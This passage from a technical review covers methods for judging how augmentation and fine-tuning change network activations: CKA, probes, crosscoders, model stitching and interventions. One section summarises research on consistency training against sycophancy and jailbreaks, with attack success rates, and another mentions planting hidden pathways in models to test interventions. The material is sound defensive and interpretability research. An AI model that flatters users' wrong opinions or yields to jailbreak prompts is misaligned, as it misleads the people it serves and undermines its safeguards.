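*Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020), another competition entry, combined several measures because any single one seemed unlikely to be enough. It also cites a study of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, which found that tests on a small number of networks can mislead. After the competition, accuracy on synthetic test images proved highly predictive of generalisation, but it does not show what inside a network makes it generalise. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) still describes prediction without outside data as an open research problem.

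Accuracy on random labels can indicate that memorisation has begun. In the ImageNet transformer, Becker and colleagues found that random-label accuracy started to rise slightly before training and test accuracy diverged, at around epoch 20. Penalising memorisation raised the transformer's test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suggest that memorising helps when the training set has too few examples of each kind to reveal the real pattern. Part of the drop on CIFAR-100 may also arise because its test set contains near-copies of training images, which give an advantage to a network that memorises.

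## Applying the methods to language models

CKA, invariance scores and probes start from a matrix with one row per input. A language model produces one row per token, and rewording a prompt usually changes the number of tokens, so the rows of the original and altered prompts don't line up. Training a large model several times is also too expensive for most researchers, so they can often compare only one model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

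### Which token to measure

Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. An alteration near the end of a prompt leaves the activations for all earlier tokens unchanged, so averaging over tokens would make a model look more invariant to a late alteration than to the same alteration at the start. The last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt, and they give one row per prompt whatever its length.

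In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) recorded the last token's activations while six models processed the same texts or images under different instructions, such as naming the topic or the emotion. On their scale, the instruction changed the activations by 0.0001 to 0.01 in early layers and by 0.1 to 1 in the last layers, so distances at different depths need separate baselines.

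Much of this change was a shift, a rotation and a uniform change of scale that were the same for every input. None of these affects CKA, but a plain distance includes them in full. When the researchers applied a transformation combining all three to one layer's activations, the model's answers moved closer to those it gave under the other instruction. Two sets of activations can therefore have a CKA of 1 and still lead to different answers.

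A single global score can also hide changes among similar prompts. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models by correlating the distances between their representations of sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Rewording a prompt probably moves its representation a short distance, so the effect of rewording may be easiest to find among close neighbours.

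### The residual stream

A transformer carries a running sum from layer to layer, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum $h_l$ and adds its own output $F_l$:

$$h_{l+1}=h_l+F_l(h_l).$$

A difference that arises in layer 5 stays in the sum after layer 6, even if layer 6 adds the same numbers for both prompts. Comparing the layers' outputs as well as the sums therefore helps to find where training changed something.

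A few units in the residual stream often have far larger activations than the rest. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) found that these outliers appear early in training, mostly in layers that take the residual stream as input, and *S2D* (2026) describes them as increasingly prominent in modern transformers. If one unit differs by 100 between two prompts, it adds as much to the squared distance between their activations as 10,000 units that each differ by 1. Dividing each unit by its standard deviation, or repeating the measurement without the largest units, shows whether the outliers produced the result.

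### What middle layers show

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how evenly a model's activations spread over different directions. They mainly use an entropy that is calculated like the logarithm of effective rank, but from the squares of the singular values. Four equally strong directions give ln 4, or 1.39. If one direction has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. Prompt entropy applies the formula to the tokens of one prompt, and dataset entropy applies it to one averaged row per prompt. (The paper states that effective rank never exceeds the exponential of this entropy. With the usual definition of effective rank, the reverse is true.)

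They also measured how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. Let $v_k$ be the step from token $k$ to the next one, and $\theta_k$ the angle between $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$. A prompt of $L$ tokens has $L-2$ such angles, and its curvature $\bar C$ is their average:

$$\bar C=\frac{\theta_1+\dots+\theta_{L-2}}{L-2},\qquad \cos\theta_k=\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\|v_k\|\,\|v_{k+1}\|}.$$

To measure invariance, the researchers made two altered copies of each prompt with small errors such as swapped characters. They scored the copies with three metrics. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, is low when copies of the same prompt are close together and different prompts are far apart. LiDAR compares the spread among copies of a prompt with the spread between prompts, and DiME compares correct pairs of copies with random pairs. Like the normalised scores for image networks, these metrics measure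 the effect of an alteration relative to the differences between inputs.

Skean and colleagues tested every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The smaller gains may come partly from picking the best of many layers.

Prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, which predicts text from left to right, but stayed high throughout BERT, which reads the whole text at once. The type of data does not seem to explain this contrast, because a vision transformer trained to predict the next patch of an image had the same dip and performed best in its middle layers. In four other vision transformers, performance improved steadily towards the last layer.

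Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance keeping useful information with discarding noise. Their invariance scores only partly fit this explanation. They interpret higher LiDAR scores as stronger invariance. Larger models had higher scores, but within Pythia-410M the score was lowest in the middle layers. They also report that all their measures are strongly associated with task performance, but they use distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether higher scores go with better or worse performance. The layer that works best on a task is therefore not necessarily the most invariant one.

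The text also affects these scores. Longer prompts raised the entropy, repeated tokens lowered it in the middle layers, and random tokens raised it in the first few. An augmentation that lengthens prompts could raise the measured entropy even if the model stayed the same. Comparing two models on identical texts avoids this problem.

The study compared Llama3-8B with two versions fine-tuned to represent texts as vectors. Both versions were more invariant to altered prompts than the original model, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other, so entropy cannot replace an invariance score. In at least one version, a token's activations could also depend on later text, which may account for part of its greater invariance. The study did not compare models trained with and without augmentation.

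### Rewording changes where a model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied augmentation during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the basic dataset, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the sentences in a fixed order. The augmented datasets added reworded biographies, shuffled the sentences or replaced pronouns with the person's full name.

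The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Without augmentation, a model could memorise the biographies but answer almost none of the new questions, regardless of its size or how long it was trained. Rewording and shuffling improved the answers considerably.

Probes on individual tokens suggested why. After augmented training, a nearly linear probe could read a person's details from the activations at the person's name. Without augmentation, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. This makes sense, because in a single fixed text all the preceding words help to predict the next detail, while the name is the only clue shared by every version of an augmented biography. Averaging the activations over all tokens might have hidden the change.

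Adding questions to the pretraining data also helped, without augmentation. A model that saw questions about half of the people during pretraining correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, with only one biography per person. Augmenting some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies were not augmented.

### Weight decay and dropout in pretraining

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained five groups of models, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights each, and varied only the weight decay within each group. They trained linear probes on the last token's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews and to sort news articles by topic. The probes tended to do better at every layer of models pretrained with higher weight decay. This held in all five groups, so chance differences between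 runs probably don't explain it.

Higher weight decay also helped the models learn new tasks during fine-tuning, although it sometimes made their pretraining results worse. In one group, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the results after fine-tuning. In ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, the objectives that most separated the training classes produced worse features for other tasks. The two findings are compatible because the language models were not trained to separate texts by sentiment or topic.

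Besides making probing easier, weight decay narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. In one group, raising it to 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. The experiments don't isolate the contribution of each change, so easier probing may not be what improved fine-tuning.

Large language models usually go through their training text only once, which leaves little opportunity to overfit, and developers have largely stopped using dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout. The models without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering.

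They also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. MEND, which edits the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which edits the activations of the first and last tokens in four layers, worked equally well with and without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, so an edit to the weights can miss some of them. The equal results for ReFT suggest that the facts were about as accessible in the activations with dropout as without it, but ReFT learns a separate edit for each model and could compensate for differences between them. The researchers chose not to probe the activations directly because recent work had found such probes too dependent on the input.

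*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Such compensation therefore does not show that a model was trained with dropout.

*Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) counted units with unusually large activations in models pretrained with different amounts of dropout. By one rule, there were two such units at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4 and one at 0.8. By an established definition with a higher threshold, there were none at any dropout rate, so the apparent effect depends on the threshold. There is little direct evidence of how dropout affects a language model's activations.

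### Training a model to ignore part of a prompt

Fine-tuning on altered prompts takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. A clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2?" with the answer choices 5 and 4. The altered prompt, which they call wrapped, begins with a statement that the user likes the answer 5. Consistency training teaches the model to treat both prompts the same way.

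Output-based training, a method from earlier work, records the model's answer to the clean prompt and then trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. This is ordinary augmentation with the model's own answers as labels.

Activation-based training, their new method, acts on the residual stream and uses no answers. For a model with weights $\theta$, let $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ be the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$. The loss is

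$$\ell=\mathbb E_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\right\|^2\right],$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $\mathbb E_{t,l}$ averages over layers and matching tokens. The symbol sg means that training treats the clean activations as a fixed target. The model therefore can't lower the loss by shrinking all its activations, which Hernández-García and colleagues prevented in image networks by dividing by the distance between images.

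The two prompts have different lengths, so the loss needs a rule for matching tokens. Irpan and colleagues use the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. This run can include the whole question if the user's opinion comes first, but may consist only of the markers that end the prompt if the added text comes last. In early experiments, training on all token positions made the model's behaviour diverge, while training on the shared ending was more stable.

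### Replacing the activations directly

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. While the model processed the wrapped prompt, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt, a technique called activation patching. The table shows how often the model avoided the suggested answer, along with the result of the activation-based training.

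| Gemma 2 2B | Avoided the suggested answer (%) |
|---|---|
| No change | 49 |
| Patching at layer 20 only | 65 |
| Patching at all layers | 86 |
| Activation-based training | 64 |

Even without a hint, the model would sometimes choose the suggested answer, so it would not realistically avoid that answer 100% of the time. After activation-based training, it got 58.6% of the ordinary questions right. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose any particular one about 14% of the time and avoid it about 86% of the time. Patching all layers therefore removed nearly all of the suggestion's effect, while training closed about two-fifths of the gap between 49% and 86%.

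The paper's text describes patching every position in the prompt, but a figure caption mentions only the shared final tokens. If only those tokens were patched, the model could still draw on the user's opinion from earlier tokens while writing its answer, so the nearly complete effect fits better with patching every position.

### Similar behaviour, different activations

Activation-based and output-based training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts across five models. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses in Gemma 3 4B to find out whether the two methods worked in the same way. Activation-based training brought the activations closer together but hardly lowered the output loss. Output-based training lowered the output loss, but the activations moved further apart. The researchers conclude that the two methods change the model differently.

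Output-based training made the model's answers less sensitive to the user's opinion, but a researcher who measured only activation distance would have concluded the opposite. For example, suppose a layer has two units and the rest of the network uses only the first. Before training, the clean prompt gives (2, 0) and the wrapped prompt gives (0, 0), so the answer may change even though the distance is only 2. If after training the clean prompt still gives (2, 0) but the wrapped prompt gives (2, 5), the distance has grown to 5 but the answer stays the same.

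The increase may also have another cause. The distance they tracked appears to be the activation-based loss, which compares the wrapped prompt in the current model with the clean prompt in the model before training. Leaving out the token and layer, that difference has two parts:

$$h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(p_{\text{clean}})=\big[h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_\theta(p_{\text{clean}})\big]+\big[h_\theta(p_{\text{clean}})-h_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(p_{\text{clean}})\big].$$

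The left-hand bracket is the current model's response to the added text, and the right-hand bracket is how far training has moved its activations for clean prompts. Output-based training doesn't constrain those activations, so the loss could rise even if the current model's response to the added text had shrunk. The loss would also rise if training made all activations larger. Measuring the left-hand bracket separately and dividing it by the distance between activations for different prompts would distinguish these possibilities.

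The same problem affects any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, because further training on almost any data changes the activations. A fairer control is a copy of the original model fine-tuned for the same number of steps on clean prompts only. If each version is trained with several seeds, the permutation tests used for image networks also apply.

The two methods differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that add text to a harmful request so that the model answers instead of refusing. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large commercial model, these attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time after activation-based training and 5.7% after output-based training. But the output-trained model answered fewer harmless requests that looked harmful (75.5% compared with 88.3%). Similar results on sycophancy were thus a poor guide to how the models would handle other altered prompts. *Mitigating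 Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) found that activation-based training was more effective against attacks that adapt to the defence in most cases across five reasoning models.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A distance shows how far activations moved but not which features changed. A crosscoder looks for those features by describing the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B before and after fine-tuning for chat. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder approximates their activations as

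$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The strength $f_j(x)$ of feature $j$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own activation pattern $d_j$ for that feature and its own constant $b$. Training keeps most strengths at zero for any given text, so that each feature is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

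The original training method can produce such features by mistake. It penalises each feature by $f_j(x)$ times the combined length of its two patterns. If a feature is weak in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base pattern to zero even though the base model still has the feature. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. Training can also split a shared feature in two without increasing the penalty, which they call latent decoupling. One feature with a pattern of length 1 in each model receives the same penalty as two equally active features that each have a pattern of length 1 in only one model.

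One test of whether a feature is really specific to the chat model starts by finding the factor by which the feature's chat pattern must be multiplied to best fit the base model's activations. It then divides this factor by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Repeating the calculation on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstructed part detects decoupling.

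Most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only features from the original method failed this check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalise the patterns' lengths directly. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the check.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features they tested reduced the difference from the real chat model's predictions by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. But over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder didn't reconstruct had at least as much effect as all its features combined. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from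 an old one that now responds to different text.

Several papers use crosscoders in other settings. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compare fine-tuned models with their base models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tuning on a narrow topic, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures by matching their tokens.

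Researchers do not appear to have applied crosscoders to data augmentation yet. One could fine-tune two copies of a model, one on clean prompts and one on altered versions of them, and train a crosscoder on both copies' activations for the same clean text. Training a second crosscoder on two copies fine-tuned on clean prompts with different seeds would show how many features appear exclusive to one copy even without augmentation.

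## Judging a claim about a trained model from activation evidence

A lower CKA, a higher invariance score and a crosscoder feature found in only one of two models all describe activations. Claims about trained models usually go further, for example that a layer became invariant and that this made the network robust. The table lists such claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Rival explanation to exclude |
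|---|---|---|
| The layer differs | A difference on the same reference inputs that exceeds the seed baseline | Ordinary variation between seeds, or a recording mistake |
| It differs because of the augmentation | Several runs per condition that differ only in the augmentation, compared at equal epochs and at equal loss | Slower training, or an effect that any augmentation would have |
| It is more invariant, or holds less information | A normalised invariance score, or a probe with its baselines, in both conditions | Smaller activations, a wider spread between images, or information the probe can't extract |
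| The network relies on this | An intervention on this property alone changes the answers | The property is present but unused, or the intervention disrupts the network in general |
| This explains the robustness | Removing the property removes the gain in robustness, or adding it to an unaugmented network produces the gain | The augmentation causes both, and something else produces the robustness |
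| The robustness will hold on new inputs | Accuracy on kinds of input that were absent from training | The network copes only with familiar alterations |

Activations can't replace a test of accuracy on new inputs, and that test doesn't require them. In the earlier comparison of 100 classifiers, distances on clean images hardly predicted robustness.

Published results often support a weaker claim than the one readers remember. The ratio used by Dao and colleagues is good evidence that augmentation changed how the layers respond to altered images, but because the ratio depends on scale, it is weaker evidence that the layers became more invariant. Hernández-García and colleagues got almost the same accuracy with and without their invariance loss, which is a reason to doubt that invariant layers explain good accuracy.

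A network can also fail on altered images when it still has the information it needs. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) rotated ImageNet photos by 90 degrees, which raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 75%. They then inserted a trained linear map after one layer to undo the rotation's effect on that layer's activations. The error fell to 44% with the map after the first convolutional layer and to 53% with it after the fifth. Most of the information was still there, but the later layers couldn't use it in its rotated form.

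### Structure in untrained networks

In 2009, brain researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that analyses of neural networks produce similar false findings, and that correcting for multiple tests removes only some of them.

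Linear probes trained on BERT's activations, averaged over each text, separated positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing at every layer. But no layer did significantly better than the same probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes predicted grammatical tags instead, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers.

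A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The input layer's activations alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%, and by the end of the network the trained layers explained clearly more than the random ones. Training did improve the predictions here, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

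This test takes little compute, because 20 random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. As with the probe baselines, a claim about augmentation also needs a comparison with networks trained without it. Méloux and colleagues also suggest rotating a layer's activations at random. This is a good control for claims about single units, but it can't test a CKA score, which stays the same under any rotation.

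### Strong features and important ones

Real structure in the activations can also be misleading. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, and varied how complex each feature was, how often it occurred and when the network learned it. Simple, common or early-learned features took up much more of the representation than complex, rare or late-learned ones, even though these properties had little effect on the role each feature played in the network's behaviour.

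Learning order explains part of the gap between easy and hard features. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but other causes remained. For instance, a network can represent a complex feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of each other, so two networks that compute the same feature may look different.

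If random colour changes make a network learn colour later, colour may take up less of a layer's variance even if the network ends up relying on it as much as before. CKA and the shape distance would show a change because they give more weight to strong directions. They can also show little change when an augmentation alters a weak feature on which many answers depend.

### Correct information and a wrong answer

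*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tests whether small language models can count how many times the word "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Yet a linear probe on the last token's activations predicted the length of such lists almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99) from the first layer on. Venkatesh traced the wrong answer to one block near the end of the network, where the model's leading answer changed from 12 to 8.

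Setting that block's output to zero did not fix the model's counting. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, switched to 16 for twelve or fifteen, and was wrong for all six list lengths tested. In the larger Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of a similar block with its average over other prompts worked better. The model answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words, and its answer for ten words changed from 14 to 11. The block therefore contributes to the error, but it can't be the whole cause in the smaller model.

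Venkatesh concludes that the models represent the count correctly but fail to pass it on to the output. The probe doesn't quite establish this, because each extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have detected length instead. Varying the length of the instructions while keeping the count fixed would distinguish count from length. Even so, the activations contained enough information for the right answer when the model answered wrongly.

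### Removing a direction and swapping activations

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher can remove the property from a layer and watch the answers. Suppose a probe finds that slant lies along the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and $\mu$ is the layer's average activation. Ablating the direction replaces each image's activations $h$ with

$$h'=h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

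In network A from the earlier examples, slant has its own unit, whose average is 1. Setting that unit to its average moves both the upright 3 at (4, 2) and the slanted 3 at (4, 0) to (4, 1), so the later layers no longer receive any difference in slant between them. If the network's answers change, the researcher should also ablate a few random directions with similar variance, to check whether any similar disturbance would change the answers too.

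A network may still use a direction even if removing it leaves the answers the same. Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which two units each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing one unit changes nothing, because the other still carries the input to the output. Switching on either unit while the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both have an influence. Large networks contain many such duplicates, and dropout may encourage them.

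Swapping replaces some of an input's activations with those from another input, as in the patching test on Gemma 2 2B. In an image classifier, swapping a whole layer is often uninformative, because if the later layers receive exactly the upright image's activations, they must produce the upright image's output, whatever the swapped layer encodes. The swap therefore has to be partial, for instance along the directions that changed most with augmentation.

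### Freezing layers during augmented training

Freezing layers tests where a network can learn to handle an alteration. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023) first measured how rotation affects accuracy. Networks trained on upright MNIST digits lost about 55 percentage points of accuracy on digits rotated by random angles. On upright digits, networks trained on rotated digits scored only 1 to 2 points lower than networks trained on upright ones.

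They then took networks trained on upright images and retrained only some of the layers on rotated ones. When they retrained a single layer, higher layers generally gave better results, although the final layer did worse. This agrees with the finding by Kvinge and colleagues that the last part of a network produces most of the learned invariance. But the experiment shows where a network can learn to handle rotation after training on upright images, and ordinary augmented training may spread that learning across the layers differently.

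The choice of which layers to freeze affects the conclusion. Freezing only a middle layer doesn't hold its activations constant, because earlier layers can still change its input. Holding them constant requires freezing every layer up to and including that one. *Deep Augmentation* (2023), which applies a form of dropout inside a network as an augmentation, compared freezing the layers up to the dropout with freezing the layers after it. Which choice was better depended on where in the network the dropout was applied.

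### Joining the layers of two networks

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method with a small trainable layer at the join, because the two networks keep their features in different channels. Without it, the error exceeded 99%. They replaced the first layers of AlexNet with those of three other networks and trained only the stitching layer. On its own, AlexNet has an error of 43%. The joined networks had these errors, in per cent:

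| Replaced AlexNet layers | Other network trained on ImageNet | Trained on scenes (Places) | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| First two | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| First three | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| First four | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| All five convolutional layers | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The early layers are nearly interchangeable even between networks trained on different kinds of photograph, while the later ones depend more on the task.

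Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a score. If $B_{\le\ell}$ is the first $\ell$ layers of network B, $A_{>\ell}$ the remaining layers of network A, $s$ the stitching layer and $\mathcal L$ the test error, then

$$\text{stitching penalty}=\min_{s}\,\mathcal L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(A).$$

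In convolutional networks, the stitching layer mixes the channels at each position but can't move information between positions, which limits how much it can learn by itself. A negative penalty means that A's later layers work better with B's early layers than with A's own.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different seeds had penalties of at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. The early layers of a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR could also replace those of one trained with labels with a penalty of at most 3 points, although the CKA between the two networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the differences CKA detects hardly matter for classification. When they trained networks with a tenth or half of the labels randomised, the first half of the layers still worked as well as those of a normal network.

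A low penalty at the early layers is not evidence that training produced anything in particular, because an untrained network also had a low penalty there and a high one only at later layers.

Other studies question whether a low penalty means that two layers represent the same things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, fed the output of late layers in one small ResNet into much earlier positions in another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer finds activations that differ from those the second network normally receives but happen to give the right answers.

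Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address a problem that matters more for augmentation. Earlier work had shown that networks that rely on different image cues can have a low penalty, because ordinary stitching does not account for what each network ignores. They start from random noise and adjust it until it produces almost the same activations in the first network as a real photo. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the second network's own responses to them as the target, and test the result on real photos. If the second network is sensitive to something the first ignores, it responds differently to the adjusted noise and the photo, and the joined network performs badly. By this test, adversarially trained and ordinary networks were less similar than earlier stitching results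 had suggested.

A simpler test may be enough for a known alteration such as rotation. The researcher uses a stitching layer to connect the early layers of a network trained on rotated images to the late layers of one trained without augmentation. The stitching layer is trained on upright images only, and the combined network is then tested on rotated images. Any improvement in accuracy over the same test with two unaugmented networks must come from the early layers.

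### When an intervention leaves the normal range

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would cause, and later layers may respond to them in ways they never respond to real inputs. Even copying one unit's value from one image to another can do this. Suppose the activations of a class fill a circle of radius 1 around their average at (0, 0), and two of its images lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Giving one image the other's value for a single unit can produce (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that some swaps must leave the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the units. It also reports that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the normal range in language models.

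Many departures are harmless because the later layers ignore the direction in question. Others give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a network in which a hidden unit computes

$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

from four activations. Images of class A have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and images of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 for all four. To turn a B into an A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The image at (0, 0, 1, 0) then moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the network answers A. The intervention seems to confirm that this difference is how the network recognises class A, but the answer came entirely from a unit that no real image activates. (For the other B image, the answer changes through a unit that some A images do use.)

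Measuring how far the changed activations lie from real ones can fail to detect interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this safeguard by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which of their 1.4 million interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest real activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Those successes tended to be closer to real activations than the successes that did not rely on one.

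Examining units later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen limited every later unit to the range it shows on real prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure scored between 0.82 and 1 when the planted pathway pushed single units outside their range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

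Interventions are especially risky when a researcher optimises them for success. One method uses training to find the direction whose replacement best changes the answer. On the same task, 81% to 100% of its successes went through the planted pathways that were visible in single units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their range. The figure was about 30% in Qwen2.5-7B, in a test that barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The problem may be rare in ordinary use, although checking units' ranges would miss unusual combinations.

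Freezing largely avoids this problem because the later layers train on the activations they receive, but stitching doesn't, because the stitching layer is itself trained to make the stitched network perform well.

### A worked audit

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team reports that "rotation training made the middle layers invariant, and that is why the model is robust". It trained five image classifiers with random rotations of up to 30 degrees and five without augmentation. It chose one middle layer in advance and measured that layer's normalised invariance score.

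The average score is 0.60 with rotation training (range 0.57 to 0.63) and 0.45 without it (range 0.42 to 0.48). The groups don't overlap, and a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1/252. The distance between different images is the same in both groups, and the result also holds at equal training loss. The team may therefore claim that its training procedure made this layer more invariant to rotations of up to 30 degrees. Calling the layer "invariant" would be too strong, because a rotated copy is still 40% as far from the original as a typical other image. The claim also applies only to this layer, not to "the middle layers" in general.

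To find out whether the rotations themselves matter, the team trains five more networks with random colour changes. Their average score is 0.50, so a third of the increase also occurs without rotation. The rotation-trained networks average 0.10 higher, and each of them scores above every colour-trained network. The team can therefore claim that rotation training has an effect beyond that of colour changes. A closer control would rotate each training image and then rotate it back, which blurs the image in a similar way but leaves it upright.

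The next claim explains why the rotation-trained networks are more robust. They classify 88% of rotated images correctly, compared with 70% for the plain networks. The team freezes the five plain networks up to and including the middle layer, along with the averages used in batch normalisation, and trains the later layers on rotated images. It also joins the early layers of rotation-trained networks to the late layers of plain ones, using a stitching layer trained on upright images.

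| Network | Middle-layer score | Upright images (%) | Rotated up to 30° (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.45 | 93 | 70 |
| Colour changes | 0.50 | 93 | 72 |
| Rotations | 0.60 | 93 | 88 |
| Plain early layers, late layers retrained on rotated images | 0.45 | 92 | 82 |
| Plain early layers, late layers retrained on upright images | 0.45 | 93 | 70 |
| Early layers of one plain network joined to late layers of another | 0.45 | 91 | 70 |
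| Rotation-trained early layers joined to plain late layers | 0.60 | 91 | 77 |

Retraining the late layers recovers 12 of the 18 percentage points without changing the middle layer. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require greater invariance in that layer, so "that is why the model is robust" is not a full explanation. The joined networks gain 7 points, so something in the early layers of the rotation-trained networks also helps. It may be their invariance or another change, such as tolerance of blur. The two gains needn't add up to 18, because early and late layers can each learn to handle the same images.

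The team also tests rotations of 60 to 90 degrees, which were absent from every network's training data. The rotation-trained networks get 38% right and the plain ones 31%, so the advantage shrinks from 18 points to 7. The original claim should be revised to: "Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees made one middle layer more invariant to them. The layers up to that point contribute to the network's robustness, but later layers can provide most of it without them, and the gain is much smaller for rotations of 60 to 90 degrees."

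### Reporting checklist

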